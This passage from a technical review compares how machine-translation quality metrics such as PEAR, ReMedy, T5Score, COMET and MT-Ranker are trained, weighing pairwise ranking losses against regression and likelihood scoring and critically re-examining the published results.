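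PEAR uses the human scores unchanged. It trains first on DA-style ratings and then on MQM, where the same difference in quality corresponds to a much smaller difference in score. To ease the change, it multiplies the model's output by a positive scale factor, which is frozen in the first stage and learned in the second, so the model can then shrink all its predicted differences at once. However, a single factor can't correct for a scale with a different shape.

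The choice of δ also depends on the scale. A prediction error of 4.5 points is small on a scale from 0 to 100, but on the MQM scale it is almost as large as the penalty for a major translation error. PEAR's loss therefore treats many prediction errors on DA data as large and most on MQM data as small.

COMET-RANK uses a fixed margin, so the spread of annotators' scores doesn't enter the loss directly, although it still affects which pairs clear the 25-point threshold. The fixed margin also prevents COMET-RANK from learning from the size of the gap between two scores.

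### The free zero point

Adding 5 to the scores of both translations in a pair changes neither the lead nor the loss. The metric could even add a different constant for each source sentence:

new score = old score + c(source)

Adding a constant to the metric's scores for all translations of one source sentence would leave every pairwise training loss unchanged, because both translations in a pair have the same source. The loss therefore doesn't fix the zero point of the scores, which can differ from one source sentence to the next. Regression training does fix it, since a metric whose scores are all 5 points too high makes an error on every example.

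Some metrics have a natural maximum score. T5Score's log-probabilities can't rise above zero, and in COMET-RANK, a translation identical to the reference has a distance of zero from it and gets the top score of 1. Neither maximum corresponds to a human rating. An output of zero from PEAR means a predicted tie, but that output measures only the difference between two translations. PEAR also computes an internal value for each translation, but its developers caution against reading those values as absolute quality scores.

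A user can't read a score of 0.8 from such a metric as 80 DA points, or use it as a cutoff for rejecting translations, without first checking the metric's scores against rated translations. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in T5Score, which they expect to be better at ranking than at predicting absolute scores.

ReMedy's final scores lie between 0 and 1, but a translation's score depends on which other translations the user evaluates with it. After training, Tan and Monz convert each raw score r into σ(r/τ), and for each language pair they choose the τ that spreads the results most evenly over 20 equal bins. For the strong English–German systems of 2022, most raw scores fell between 4 and 6, which led to τ = 1.8. Raw scores of 4.09 and 5.00 became 0.907 and 0.941, whereas τ = 1 would have made them 0.984 and 0.993. For a set of translations of more varied quality, the same procedure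 gave τ = 0.7, which would turn 5.00 into 0.999.

### ReMedy's runaway scores

When Tan and Monz first trained ReMedy with the Bradley–Terry loss alone, without a margin, its scores kept growing. On WMT's 2022 test set they averaged 17.18, with a standard deviation of 5.37. To stop this, Tan and Monz added a penalty for scores above 3 or below −3:

total loss = Bradley–Terry loss + 0.1 × average of [max(r − 3, 0)² + max(−3 − r, 0)²]

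The limits are −3 and 3 because the sigmoid makes about 90% of its rise between them. The mean fell to 1.33 and the standard deviation to 0.50. The limits are soft, since the penalty for a score of 5 is only 0.1 × 2² = 0.4. The 9-billion-parameter version of ReMedy regularly exceeded them on English–German.

Tan and Monz point out that the loss depends only on relative differences and so sets no bound on the scores, which explains the growth. If the scores −1.00 and −1.20 both rise by 17, to 16.00 and 15.80, the lead is still 0.20 and the loss is exactly the same. The loss therefore neither rewards nor penalises a rise in the mean. Elsewhere in the paper, Tan and Monz attribute the growth to higher scores for all translations making the sigmoid's output larger and so reducing the loss, but the formula doesn't support this.

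The loss rewards a wider gap between the two scores in a correctly ordered pair. If a metric already orders most pairs correctly, multiplying all its scores by ten makes those gaps ten times as wide and usually lowers the total loss. The reported figures fit this explanation. Without the penalty, the mean was about 13 times as large as with it, and the standard deviation was about 11 times as large. An upward shift alone would have left the standard deviation near 0.50.

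The mean score probably rose as a side effect. ReMedy's last layer computes a weighted sum of the language model's features. Larger weights widen the gaps between translations' scores, but they also magnify whatever the translations have in common, which shifts the mean. This explanation is an inference from the summary figures of two separate training runs, and confirming it would require scores recorded during training.

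The penalty also raised system-level accuracy from 79.6% to 90.9% and segment-level accuracy from 52.2% to 54.9%. A shift or uniform stretch of the scores can't explain this difference, because neither changes the order of the translations. The unpenalised metric must have ranked them less accurately. It may have fitted mislabelled pairs too closely, because a loss that always rewards a wider gap between two scores does so even when the label is wrong. Tan and Monz didn't test this explanation.

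The hinge loss is less prone to runaway scores, because a pair stops pushing once it meets its margin.

### Did the rating margin help ReMedy?

Tan and Monz added the parts of their method one at a time to a 2-billion-parameter ReMedy model and tested each version on the 2022 MQM data.

| Version | System accuracy | Segment accuracy | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry loss alone | 79.6% | 52.2% | 17.18 | 5.37 |
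| With the penalty | 90.9% | 54.9% | 1.33 | 0.50 |
| With the penalty and rating margin | 89.8% | 55.2% | 1.93 | 0.63 |
| With the conversion to 0–1 as well | 90.5% | 55.9% | 0.82 | 0.08 |

The rating margin raised segment accuracy by 0.3 points and lowered system accuracy by 1.1. Tan and Monz discuss only the gain. Both changes are small. The system accuracies are consistent with a test on 274 pairs of systems, in which case the metric ranked three fewer pairs correctly with the margin. The table has only one result per version, so it doesn't show how much the figures vary between training runs.

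In the last row, the full method has a slightly higher average of the two accuracies than the version with only the penalty (73.2% against 72.9%). This difference can't be attributed to the margin alone, because no version uses the 0–1 conversion without the margin. The conversion can't reverse the order of two translations in the same language pair, and Tan and Monz say it helps only with ties. But it can change which system has the higher average, because it compresses some parts of the scale more than others. This may be why system accuracy rose from 89.8% to 90.5%.

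The units of the margin are a larger uncertainty. Tan and Monz define the margin as the difference between raw ratings and don't mention rescaling it. But their threshold makes every DA margin at least 25, while the penalty applies to scores outside the range from −3 to 3. Two scores can therefore differ by at most 6 without a penalty, which is less than a quarter of the smallest DA margin.

If the training program used these raw gaps, the metric would learn almost nothing from the margin about how far apart two DA ratings were. With a lead of 6, a 25-point pair has a loss of about 19 and a 90-point pair a loss of about 84. Both pairs are so far short of the margin that the loss pushes their scores apart with practically full force, as it does for the T5Score pairs that never reach their margin. That force would drive the scores of easily distinguished translations to at least 8 and −8 before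 the penalty balanced it. A standard deviation of 0.63 on the test set looks too small for this, which suggests that the program shrinks the gaps first.

MQM gaps suit the range better, since a minor error requires a lead of 1 and a major error a lead of 5. But without rescaling, the DA pairs in the same training data would require much larger leads for similar differences in quality. The rating-margin result is therefore hard to apply to other metrics unless we know which units ReMedy's training program used.

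## How does margin training differ from likelihood training?

T5Score applies its margin loss to a text generator's log-probabilities. Two older metrics, Prism and BARTScore, use the same kind of score, but their generators learn only from example texts, not human ratings. T5Score trains its generator first on example texts and then on rated pairs, so its results show what the ratings add.

### Scoring a text by its probability

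A text generator writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the input and the tokens so far. A likelihood metric gives the generator a reference or source as input, but reads off the probability of each token in an existing translation instead of letting the generator write its own. The score is the average of the logarithms:

H(y | x) = (1/m) × [log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | y₁, x) + … + log p(yₘ | y₁ … yₘ₋₁, x)]

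Here x is the input and y is the translation, with m tokens. *Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation in Many Languages via Zero-Shot Paraphrasing* (Thompson and Post, 2020) gives these Prism scores for the reference "Jason went to school at the University of Madrid."

| Output | Least likely token | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the reference | "went" (−0.26) | −0.13 |
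| Jason attended the University of Madrid. | "attended" (−2.01) | −0.57 |
| Jason will go to school at the University of Madrid. | "will" (−9.77) | −0.99 |
| Jason went to school at the University of Berlin. | "Berlin" (−10.34) | −1.06 |
| Jason went school at University of Madrid. | "school" (−7.21) | −1.43 |

The correct paraphrase scores above all three faulty outputs but well below the copy. Averaging over tokens also reduces the effect of an error in a longer sentence. "Berlin" lowers the score by 0.93 in this 11-token sentence, but the same mistake in a 33-token sentence would lower it by only 0.31, which is less than the harmless "attended" lowers it here.

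Thompson and Post wanted their metric, Prism, to give the highest score to an exact copy of the reference, since small changes in wording often change the meaning slightly. An ordinary paraphrasing model learns to change the wording, so they instead trained a translation model for 39 languages on 99.8 million sentence pairs and had it "translate" English into English. Prism averages H(output | reference) and H(reference | output), because the first alone penalises missing content less than added content.

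*BARTSCORE* (Yuan, Neubig and Liu, 2021) uses the pretrained generator BART to compute the probability of one text given another, and the user chooses the direction. The probability of a summary given its source document is suited to measuring factual accuracy, while the probability of the reference given the summary is suited to measuring coverage. On WMT's 2019 translations into English, BART without further training had an average Kendall-like correlation of 0.281 with human judgements. Further training on news summaries and paraphrases raised this to 0.331, close to COMET's 0.339.

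Adding the words "such as" to the text raised the German–English correlation from 0.205 to 0.238. Yuan and colleagues present this as an easy improvement, but it also shows how much these scores depend on things unrelated to translation quality.

### Learning from one text or from two

Likelihood training minimises the negative log-likelihood of an example text y:

loss = −(1/m) × [log p(y₁ | x) + … + log p(yₘ | y₁ … yₘ₋₁, x)]

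This is the score above with its sign reversed. If the example is "The dog ran outside" and the generator gives "ran" a probability of 0.25, that token adds −1.39 to the sum inside the brackets. At a probability of 0.5, it would add −0.69. Every token has its own target, and raising the probability of "ran" takes probability away from the other words that could appear there.

Likelihood training can use any collection of translations or paraphrases, which are far more plentiful than human ratings. But its loss treats each example as correct and everything else as wrong, and never compares two imperfect translations.

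The hinge loss from the previous section makes that comparison. While a pair falls short of its margin, the gradient raises the better text's average log-probability, as likelihood training would, and lowers the worse text's. Suppose "The dog ran outside" is the better text and "The dog walked outside" the worse one, with one token per word. "The dog" has the same probability in both, so it cancels, and the lead is

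¼ × [log p(ran) − log p(walked) + log p(outside | The dog ran) − log p(outside | The dog walked)]

Training therefore acts mainly on the choice between "ran" and "walked", although the annotator rated only whole sentences. But if two longer translations differ in ten places and only one difference is an error, the loss changes the probabilities at all ten. The shared opening also cancels only partly if the translations have different lengths, because each translation's average is taken over its own length.

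Because a margin loss depends only on the difference between the two texts' scores, it can fall even while the model assigns both texts a lower probability. This doesn't matter for a metric that only ranks texts, but it can ruin the model's ability to generate them.

### When the likelier wording is worse

Common wording tends to be probable even when a rarer word would be more accurate. For the German source "Der Hund ist rausgerannt", the translation "The dog dashed outside" conveys that the dog ran, while "The dog went outside" does not. Suppose a generator gives "went" a probability of 0.30 and "dashed" 0.02, and gives each of the other three words 0.90 in both sentences. The bland translation then scores −0.38, higher than the more accurate one at −1.06.

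Likelihood training on "The dog ran outside" would lower the probability of alternatives to "ran", such as "dashed", but the example doesn't show which alternative is better. A rated pair of sentences with two of these alternatives shows which one annotators prefer. If they prefer the sentence with "dashed", the margin loss trains the metric to score it higher than the other sentence by at least the chosen margin.

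There is some evidence that this problem is common. In *BRIO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) had BART write several summaries of each news article, then picked the best and worst by ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference. BART gave the better summary the higher probability only 54.8% of the time, barely above chance, although the best summaries averaged 54.0 on ROUGE-1 and the worst averaged 33.5. The test is somewhat unfair to BART because ROUGE is a rough measure of quality. BART had also found all the candidates by searching for probable texts, so their probabilities were probably close together.

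In *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024) prompted language models to score sentences generated from structured data. They then correlated each sentence's log-likelihood with the amount by which the model's score exceeded the human rating. The correlation was 0.17 for Llama 2 and 0.38 for GPT-3.5, for which they had to use Llama 2's likelihoods.

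For GPT-3.5, the bias was stronger on relevance (0.43) than on fluency (0.26). This makes sense because common wording is some evidence that a sentence is fluent but little evidence that it includes the right facts. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) found a similar preference for predictable text when language models rated summaries. Both studies tested models that write out a score, whereas Prism and BARTScore use a text's probability as its score, so the same preference is built in.

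### From BRIO to T5Score

T5Score's loss comes from BRIO, Liu and colleagues' method for training summarisers. They rank a generator's candidate summaries by ROUGE and apply a hinge loss to every pair. The margin is proportional to the difference in rank, so the required gap in model score between the first and fourth summaries is three times that between the first and second.

A generator trained on this loss alone can no longer write summaries, so they also trained a version on the sum of the two losses:

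total loss = likelihood loss + γ × margin loss

On CNN/DailyMail news articles, γ = 100 worked best and raised ROUGE-1 from 44.29 to 47.78. The version trained on the margin loss alone could still rank summaries, and the ones it selected from BART's output scored 47.28. But both the training labels and the test scores were based on ROUGE, so these gains don't show that readers would prefer the new summaries.

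Qin and colleagues replaced ROUGE with human ratings and the difference in rank with the difference in rating. They also separated the two losses into consecutive stages:

1. They trained mT5, a pretrained multilingual generator, with the likelihood loss on ParaCotta, a collection of machine-made paraphrases in 17 languages. They kept only paraphrases that shared few words with the original. This gives the "unsupervised" T5Score, which has used no ratings.
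2. They trained the result with the margin loss on pairs built from WMT's DA ratings for 2017 to 2019. This gives the "supervised" version.

Both stages use the same scoring function, so the second needs no new layer. For the XL version, which has 3.7 billion parameters, the first stage used at most 100,000 examples and the second at most 1.6 million.

Half of the second stage's examples run from translation to reference. Both members of each pair then have the same output, the reference, and differ only in the translation given as input. Training makes the reference easier to predict from the better translation than from the worse one, which should favour translations that preserve the reference's content.

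### What the ratings added

The table shows the XL version before and after margin training, with correlations multiplied by 100. The DA test covers 18 language pairs, and the MQM row averages two language pairs over two years.

| Test | Agreement measure | Likelihood stage only | After margin training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA 2020, segments | Kendall-like | 33.3 | 36.0 |
| MQM 2020 and 2021, segments | Kendall-like | 19.3 | 22.3 |
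| DA 2020, systems | Kendall | 69.0 | 73.5 |
| DA 2020, systems | Pearson | 88.6 | 90.2 |
| Summaries, focus | Kendall-like | 50.7 | 43.2 |
| Summaries, coverage | Kendall-like | 46.4 | 32.5 |

The ratings helped on all four translation measures. At segment level on the DA test, the average rose from 46.7 to 51.4 for translation out of English, but only from 22.5 to 23.6 for translation into English.

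The DA gain may be somewhat inflated. Qin and colleagues tuned their settings and chose the final model on English–Czech, English–Polish, English–Russian and Russian–English. They don't give the year of this data, but WMT's news translation task had no Polish from 2017 to 2019, so at least the Polish data probably came from the 2020 test set. These four pairs account for about half of the gain, and the average on the other 14 rises from 33.0 to 34.6. The four may also have improved more for other reasons, such as the Czech and Russian ratings in the training data.

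The supervised version had an advantage on the 2021 MQM test because it had also trained on the 2020 MQM ratings. Without them, its two-year MQM average would be about 21.9 instead of 22.3, so DA ratings account for most of that improvement.

At system level, T5Score beat COMET on Kendall's correlation (73.5 against 72.4) but not on Pearson's (90.2 against 91.5). The Pearson deficit comes from one language pair, English–Inuktitut, where T5Score's correlation was 61.3 and COMET's was 86.0. Over the other 17 pairs, their averages were 91.9 and 91.8. Qin and colleagues attribute the deficit to T5Score's weakness on absolute scores, but T5Score also ranked the Inuktitut systems less accurately (23.6 against 38.2 on Kendall's correlation), so that weakness doesn't fully explain its poor results on the pair.

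### Does the likelihood stage help?

Qin and colleagues also trained two smaller versions on the rated pairs, with and without the likelihood stage. The likelihood stage slightly improved all four system-level results. For the Large version, for example, Kendall's correlation rose from 71.7 to 72.5 and Pearson's from 89.8 to 90.7. At segment level, the Large version improved from 34.3 to 35.4, but the Base version fell from 33.9 to 33.7.

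Their conclusion that the likelihood stage is necessary is too strong. Nearly all of the Large version's segment-level gain again comes from English–Inuktitut, where the correlation rose from 14.8 to 33.4. The average over the other 17 pairs rose by only 0.1. The likelihood stage may prevent an occasional bad failure, but one language pair is weak evidence for that.

### Worse on summaries

Margin training on translation ratings made T5Score worse at evaluating summaries. The test used summaries in eight languages that annotators had rated for focus (how much of the summary's content is also in the reference) and coverage (how much of the reference's content the summary includes). The Large version's performance fell from 52.5 to 35.3 on focus and from 47.4 to 27.3 on coverage, a larger drop than the XL version's.

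The test is small. Each language has 135 documents, each summarized by two systems, which gives at most 135 pairs. Russian accounts for much of the decline. On Russian coverage, the XL version fell from 68.6 to −7.8, so it ordered slightly more pairs wrongly than correctly. These Russian summaries are unusual in some way, since one version of ROUGE scored −66.7 on them. Without Russian, XL's focus average falls only from 49.8 to 47.4 and its coverage average from 43.2 to 38.2. On English coverage, XL improved from 33.3 to 52.9.

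Qin and colleagues suggest that training on translation data made the metric less suitable for summaries. The margin loss may not be the cause, because COMET, which was trained on translation ratings by regression, also scored below the unsupervised T5Score on both measures (45.3 and 38.4).

### What later metrics kept

Several translation metrics since T5Score (2023) still train on rated pairs but don't use likelihood as the score. ReMedy (Tan and Monz) removes the part of the language model that predicts the next token, so only the linear scoring layer produces an output. PEAR also uses a scoring network, on top of an encoder that cannot generate text. Remedy-R (Tan and colleagues) trains a language model to write out its scores, rewarding it for ranking two translations correctly and for coming close to the human scores.

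The best evidence for dropping likelihood comes from chat assistants. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of reward models with the same starting model, data and Bradley–Terry loss. In each pair, one model computed its score from log-probabilities and the other from a linear layer. The log-probability models tended to be less accurate, both on the original test set and after the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses.

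Their mathematical analysis offers an explanation. Raising the log-probability of one response may not raise that of another response with the same meaning in different words, and can even lower it. In the earlier example, training on a rating that favours "dashed" might not make "raced" more probable. A linear layer takes as input the model's internal representation of the whole text, which can be similar for both sentences. On mathematics and code, however, the log-probability models did as well or better. These models' scores also differ from T5Score's, since they measure the change in a response's total log-probability from the starting model instead of an average per token.

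The same study weakens another objection to likelihood metrics, that a model must be able to write good texts before it can judge them. Razin and colleagues trained a log-probability model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. It picked the correct route from a pair 99.3% of the time but never generated a correct one.

Prism is a similar case. Its Chinese-to-English translations were about 19 BLEU points worse than the best 2019 system's, but with references it matched the best earlier metrics at scoring such translations. With only the source, it did significantly worse in every language pair except German–Czech, the only pair where its own translations beat the best competing system's.

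Other researchers have kept likelihood scoring and tried to correct its bias. *ContrastScore* (Wang, Larionov and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a fraction of a weaker model's token probability from a stronger model's, so a token gets less credit if the weaker model also assigns it a high probability. This requires no ratings. On WMT's 2023 data, adding a 3-billion-parameter model to an 8-billion-parameter one raised the average Pearson correlation from 0.536 to 0.560 when scoring used references, and from 0.566 to 0.572 when it did not.

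Wu, Lei and Monz (2025), in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, instead train a translation model so that its log-likelihoods correlate with quality scores. They sample several translations of each source sentence, score them with CometKiwi-XXL, a metric trained on human ratings, and maximise the Pearson correlation between the scores and the log-likelihoods. Like a margin loss, this doesn't constrain the absolute level of the log-probabilities, so they add a likelihood loss on the best sample. After training, the model's average log-likelihood predicts expert MQM ratings about as well as some purpose-built metrics, and sometimes better.

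## Do pairs work better than regression on the scores?

Training on rated pairs improved T5Score, but Qin and colleagues could have used the same ratings for regression. In published comparisons, metrics that learn from pairs usually agree with humans slightly better than metrics that learn to predict scores. In the best-matched comparison of modern metrics, they lead by about one percentage point, and the loss function may not be the cause.

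A controlled test would train the same model twice on the same rated translations, once to predict each score and once to rank the translations in each pair. Most published comparisons also change something else, such as the ratings, the pretrained model or the input.

Pairs should do well on WMT's tests, which mainly measure how well a metric orders translations of the same source. A regression metric also has to learn how hard each source is to translate, which doesn't help with that ordering. Tan and Monz also argue that human ratings are too noisy for regression to be reliable. This argument is weaker, because pairs built from those ratings contain the same random errors.

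### COMET-RANK learned from different ratings

Rei and colleagues compared COMET-RANK with two regression versions of COMET that used the same pretrained encoder. They tested all three on WMT's 2019 DARR pairs. COMET-RANK had the highest Kendall-like correlation in seven of the eight language pairs out of English (Russian was the exception), in five of the seven into English, and in all three without English.

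| Version | What it learned from | Average out of English | Average into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-RANK | WMT's DARR pairs from 2017 and 2018 | 0.587 | 0.333 |
| COMET-MQM | MQM scores for 12,000 translated customer-support messages | 0.521 | 0.307 |
| COMET-HTER | editing effort for 173,000 translations of technical and life-science texts | 0.503 | 0.287 |

The test conditions strongly favoured COMET-RANK. It was trained on the same kind of pairs used in the test, from the same annual campaign and with the same 25-point threshold. The regression versions were trained on other kinds of text, without any DA scores, and COMET-MQM's training data also included no translations into English. COMET-RANK's lead could therefore come from its training data instead of its loss function.

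### ReMedy and COMET-22 start from the same model

Tan and Monz trained a small version of ReMedy from XLM-R Large, the pretrained model that the regression metric COMET-22-DA is also built on. Both metrics have about 0.5 billion parameters. The table shows their accuracy on WMT's 2022 data.

| Test | COMET-22-DA | ReMedy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQM, systems | 82.8% | 85.8% | 3.0 |
| MQM, segments | 54.5% | 55.4% | 0.9 |
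| DA, systems | 86.4% | 86.6% | 0.2 |
| DA, segments | 55.4% | 55.6% | 0.2 |

The paper's text gives the first difference as 2.6 points, but the figures in its table differ by 3.0. If the test had 274 pairs of systems, as the percentages suggest, 3.0 points is eight pairs and 2.6 is seven. The pairs are not independent, because each system appears in many of them.

ReMedy was trained on both DA and MQM ratings, collected from 2017 to 2020, while COMET-22-DA, judging by its name, appears to have been trained on DA scores. This difference in training data could explain why ReMedy has a clear lead on the MQM test and almost none on the DA test. If the pairwise loss were better in general, it should have helped on both.

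The two metrics also process their input differently. COMET turns the source, the translation and the reference into separate vectors and compares them. ReMedy puts all three into one text, so the model can relate individual words in the translation to words in the source. Tan and Monz used the published COMET-22-DA instead of retraining it, so they didn't control for either difference.

Comparisons between larger metrics are even harder to interpret. On WMT's 2024 MQM data, the 9-billion-parameter ReMedy averaged 73.3% across system and segment accuracy. Two regression metrics, the 13-billion-parameter MetricX-24-Hybrid and the 24-billion-parameter XCOMET ensemble, both averaged 72.1%. But on that year's ESA ratings, ReMedy averaged 69.3%, below MetricX at 71.4% and XCOMET at 70.9%.

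Tan and Monz attribute the ESA deficit mainly to English–Hindi and English–Icelandic, and suspect that ReMedy's pretrained model, Gemma 2, was trained on too little Hindi and Icelandic text. If the choice of pretrained model can put a metric two points behind, it could also explain a one-point lead.

### PEAR has matched baselines

*PEAR* controls for much more. The paper compares its metrics with reference-free metrics that score one translation at a time and were trained with the same data, pretrained models and settings. It tests all of them on WMT's 2024 MQM data for three language pairs. Each score in the table is the average of soft pairwise accuracy for systems and pairwise accuracy with ties for segments. The extra data are about 2 million translation pairs that GPT-4.1-mini annotated in the style of MQM.

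| Parameters | Extra data | One translation at a time | PEAR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 560 million | no | 68.6 | 69.4 | 0.8 |
| 3.5 billion | no | 69.0 | 69.8 | 0.8 |
| 560 million | yes | 69.0 | 70.0 | 1.0 |
| 3.5 billion | yes | 69.4 | 70.1 | 0.7 |

PEAR leads in every row, and each PEAR model placed above its counterpart in a ranking based on significance tests. The gains are small but consistent, at 0.9 to 1.2 points for systems and 0.3 to 0.8 for segments. They are about twice what the single-translation metric gained from having six times as many parameters.

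PEAR still differs in more than its loss, because it reads both translations together. If one translation of "Der Hund ist rausgerannt" has "ran" and the other has "walked", the contrast shows which word matters. A metric that scores "The dog walked outside" on its own has to find the error without that contrast.

Two experiments with the 560-million-parameter PEAR show that the gain is fragile. Replacing the Huber loss with squared error lowered the score by 0.3 points, and removing the term that makes predictions consistent when the two translations are swapped lowered it by 0.5. If the two effects add up, a version with both changes would score 68.6, the same as the baseline. The developers report no such version, and differences of a few tenths could also come from variation between training runs. The most useful missing control is a metric that scores one translation at a time but is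 trained on differences between ratings.

Scoring translations in pairs also takes more computation. Comparing 20 systems requires 190 comparisons per source sentence, whereas an ordinary metric needs 20 scores. PEAR can avoid this by comparing every system with one fixed translation. When that translation was a human reference, a version of the 560-million-parameter model trained on an additional year of data averaged 70.3, slightly more than the 70.1 it got from comparing systems directly. PEAR's rank among the tested metrics changed little when the fixed translation came from a machine, even a very poor one.

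### Is it the loss or the second translation?

An older experiment separates these two explanations. Duh (2008), in *Ranking vs. Regression in Machine Translation Evaluation*, trained two linear models on the same features, one by regression and the other by ranking. The features were BLEU statistics, such as the share of matching words and the length of the translation relative to the reference.

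Duh then gave the ranking model seven more features, which compare a translation with the other translations of the same sentence. One feature equals 1 for the translation with the largest share of matching words and 0 for the rest. The table shows the average Spearman correlation with human rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Method | Features | Correlation on the test set |
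|---|---|---|
| Smoothed BLEU, without training | BLEU statistics | 0.24 |
| Regression | each translation alone | 0.24 |
| Ranking | each translation alone | 0.25 |
| Ranking | each translation alone, plus comparisons | 0.42 |

With the same features, the choice between regression and ranking made almost no difference, but adding information about the competing translations made a large difference. Duh concluded that the training criterion was not critical, which supports the idea that PEAR gains mostly from taking both translations as input.

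The near-tie may not hold for modern metrics, though. Neither model beat smoothed BLEU by more than 0.01 on the test set, so the features may have been too weak for a better loss to make a difference. The models were also trained on human rankings, so the regression model presumably had to predict rank positions instead of quality scores.

A regression model can use comparison features whenever several translations of a sentence are available together. Duh didn't give them to the regression model, arguing that a scoring approach can't use them. With those features, regression might have improved as much as ranking did.

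### Pairs that need no ratings

Pairs have a practical advantage, whichever loss is better. A developer can delete a few words from a copy of a good translation and label the copy as worse. Regression would also need a number for how much worse it is.

Moosa, Zhang and Yin (2024), in *MT-Ranker*, used this idea to train a classifier without human ratings. It reads a source and two translations and predicts which translation is better. Training has three stages:

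1. The model learns to prefer a sentence that follows logically from the source over one that doesn't, using an existing multilingual dataset.
2. It learns to tell human translations from machine translations, with the human one always labelled better.
3. It learns from pairs of machine translations that BERTScore has ranked, and from human translations paired with damaged copies. The damage consists of dropping or replacing 15% of the words, translating the text into French and back, or translating it back and then replacing words.

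On WMT's 2020 DARR pairs, the largest version had an average Kendall-like correlation of 0.220 into English and 0.522 out of English. The best reference-free metrics trained on human ratings reached 0.176 and 0.484. The 0.484 is from T5Score, which was also trained on pairs.

The 2020 result is probably too favourable. Moosa and colleagues took training texts from WMT's DA data for 2017 to 2020, which includes the 2020 test set. The classifier saw none of the human ratings, but it could learn which text was the reference for a test sentence. The later MQM data doesn't have this problem, and there the lead over the best competitor was 0.004 for 2021 and 0.018 for 2022.

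Training on human ratings still helps. When Moosa and colleagues continued training on DARR pairs from 2017 to 2019, the classifier improved on every benchmark. PEAR, which learns from human ratings, has 560 million parameters and correctly ordered 68.0% of WMT's 2024 MQM pairs after its developers removed ties, against 65.8% for an MT-Ranker model about ten times as large. But PEAR did slightly worse on Japanese–Chinese (67.2% against 67.8%).

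A classifier that can only output "first" or "second" also cannot predict a tie or a small difference. MT-Ranker is good evidence that cheap pairs are useful, but it differs from its regression competitors in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of the loss.

### Remedy-R adds the scores back

Developers don't have to choose between order and scores. To train Remedy-R, Tan and colleagues have a language model read two translations, write an analysis and give each translation a score from 0 to 100. Reinforcement learning then makes outputs with a high reward more likely. The reward is 0 if the two scores are in the wrong order. If the order is right, it is

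reward = 1 − βψ

where ψ measures how far the scores are from the human ones and β sets the weight of that penalty. An error of e points contributes e²/50 if it is no larger than 5, and (|e| − 2.5)/5 if it is larger. ψ is the average over the two translations. If annotators gave 90 and 70 and the model gives 88 and 75, the contributions are 0.08 and 0.50, so ψ is 0.29.

Without this penalty, the model would receive the full reward for scores of 100 and 99 even if the annotators gave 100 and 0. With the penalty, ψ is 9.65 in this case, so the model would receive less for this correct ranking than for a wrong one unless β is below about 0.10 or the program caps the penalty. Tan and colleagues describe ψ as lying roughly between 0 and 1, but it exceeds 1 when both scores differ from the annotators' by more than 7.5 points.

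Tan and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter model with and without the penalty on WMT's 2022 MQM data. The penalty raised system accuracy from 87.6% to 89.1% and segment accuracy from 52.7% to 54.8%. The human scores therefore seem to contain useful information beyond their order.

Some of the segment-level gain may come from finer scores rather than better judgement. Language models tend to give the same few round numbers, and metrics with more distinct values do better on the segment measure. On the 2023 data, averaging six evaluations by the 7-billion-parameter model raised segment accuracy from 49.9% to 53.6% but left system accuracy at 93.7%. Tan and colleagues also didn't train a version on the scores alone, so it's unclear from their experiment whether the ranking part of the reward improves on regression.

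Remedy-R was trained on only about 60,000 pairs, all English–German or Chinese–English. To test it on unfamiliar input, Tan and colleagues gave it and other metrics deliberately bad translations, which should score very low. The table shows the average scores out of 100. All the metrics except GPT-4 had a reference translation.

| Metric | Empty translation | Copy of the source | Wrong language | Unrelated text |
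|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 57.0 | 69.9 | 67.8 | 45.2 |
| XCOMET | 73.8 | 82.0 | 85.7 | 20.3 |
| GPT-4, prompted to follow ESA | 14.0 | 11.1 | 14.3 | 1.3 |
| Remedy-R, 7 billion | 1.0 | 76.9 | 43.7 | 1.5 |
| Remedy-R, 14 billion | 0.0 | 11.4 | 14.6 | 0.6 |
| Remedy-R, 32 billion | 0.0 | 2.8 | 8.3 | 1.3 |

A score of 57 from COMET-22 doesn't necessarily mean the same as 57 from Remedy-R, but an empty translation shouldn't outscore an unrelated one by more than 50 points, as it does with XCOMET. The two larger Remedy-R models handle all four cases well. The smallest one gives high scores to untranslated text, and its average for copied sources rises to 90.4 without a reference.

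Since all three Remedy-R models use the same kind of reward, the reward alone doesn't prevent this failure. GPT-4, which is only prompted, also gives low scores in all four cases, so the larger models' good results may come more from the underlying language model and its written analysis than from training on pairs. Tan and colleagues didn't include the original ReMedy in this test, though it would have been a useful comparison because it learns from pairs but writes no analysis.

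### How large is the advantage?

The best estimate of the gain from pairs for a modern metric is PEAR's 0.7 to 1.0 points, but PEAR reads both translations together. The effect of changing only the loss is much less certain. It could be close to zero, as in Duh's experiment. ReMedy leads COMET-22-DA by 0.2 to 3.0 points, but the two metrics differ in other ways too, so we can't tell how much of that lead comes from the loss.

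Using a larger pretrained model can improve a metric more than switching from regression to pairs. On the 2024 test used to evaluate PEAR, the reference-free version of the regression metric MetricX-24-Hybrid averaged 68.3 with 1.2 billion parameters, 69.9 with 3.7 billion and 71.4 with 13 billion. PEAR's best reference-free result was 70.5, with 3.5 billion parameters. Pairs therefore seem most useful to a developer who can't run a very large metric.

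The main tests also favour pairs by design, because they don't measure whether scores are comparable across source sentences, which is what regression helps with. The tests are fair for choosing between two systems, and pairs are a reasonable default for that task. Regression, or a combination like Remedy-R's, is the safer choice for finding the worst translations in a document, although none of these comparisons tested that task.

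## What does it mean to overfit to the annotators' scale, and do pairs prevent it?

A metric overfits to the annotators' scale when it learns to predict features of the scores that don't reflect translation quality. Overfitting normally shows up as worse results on new data, but this kind can go unnoticed. WMT collects its test scores in much the same way as its training scores, so learning to predict those features also improves the metric's test results.

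A metric can overfit to the units and range of a rating protocol, the habits of individual annotators, or the score distribution of a rating campaign, such as lower scores for hard sentences. Training on pairs removes a different part of each of these effects.

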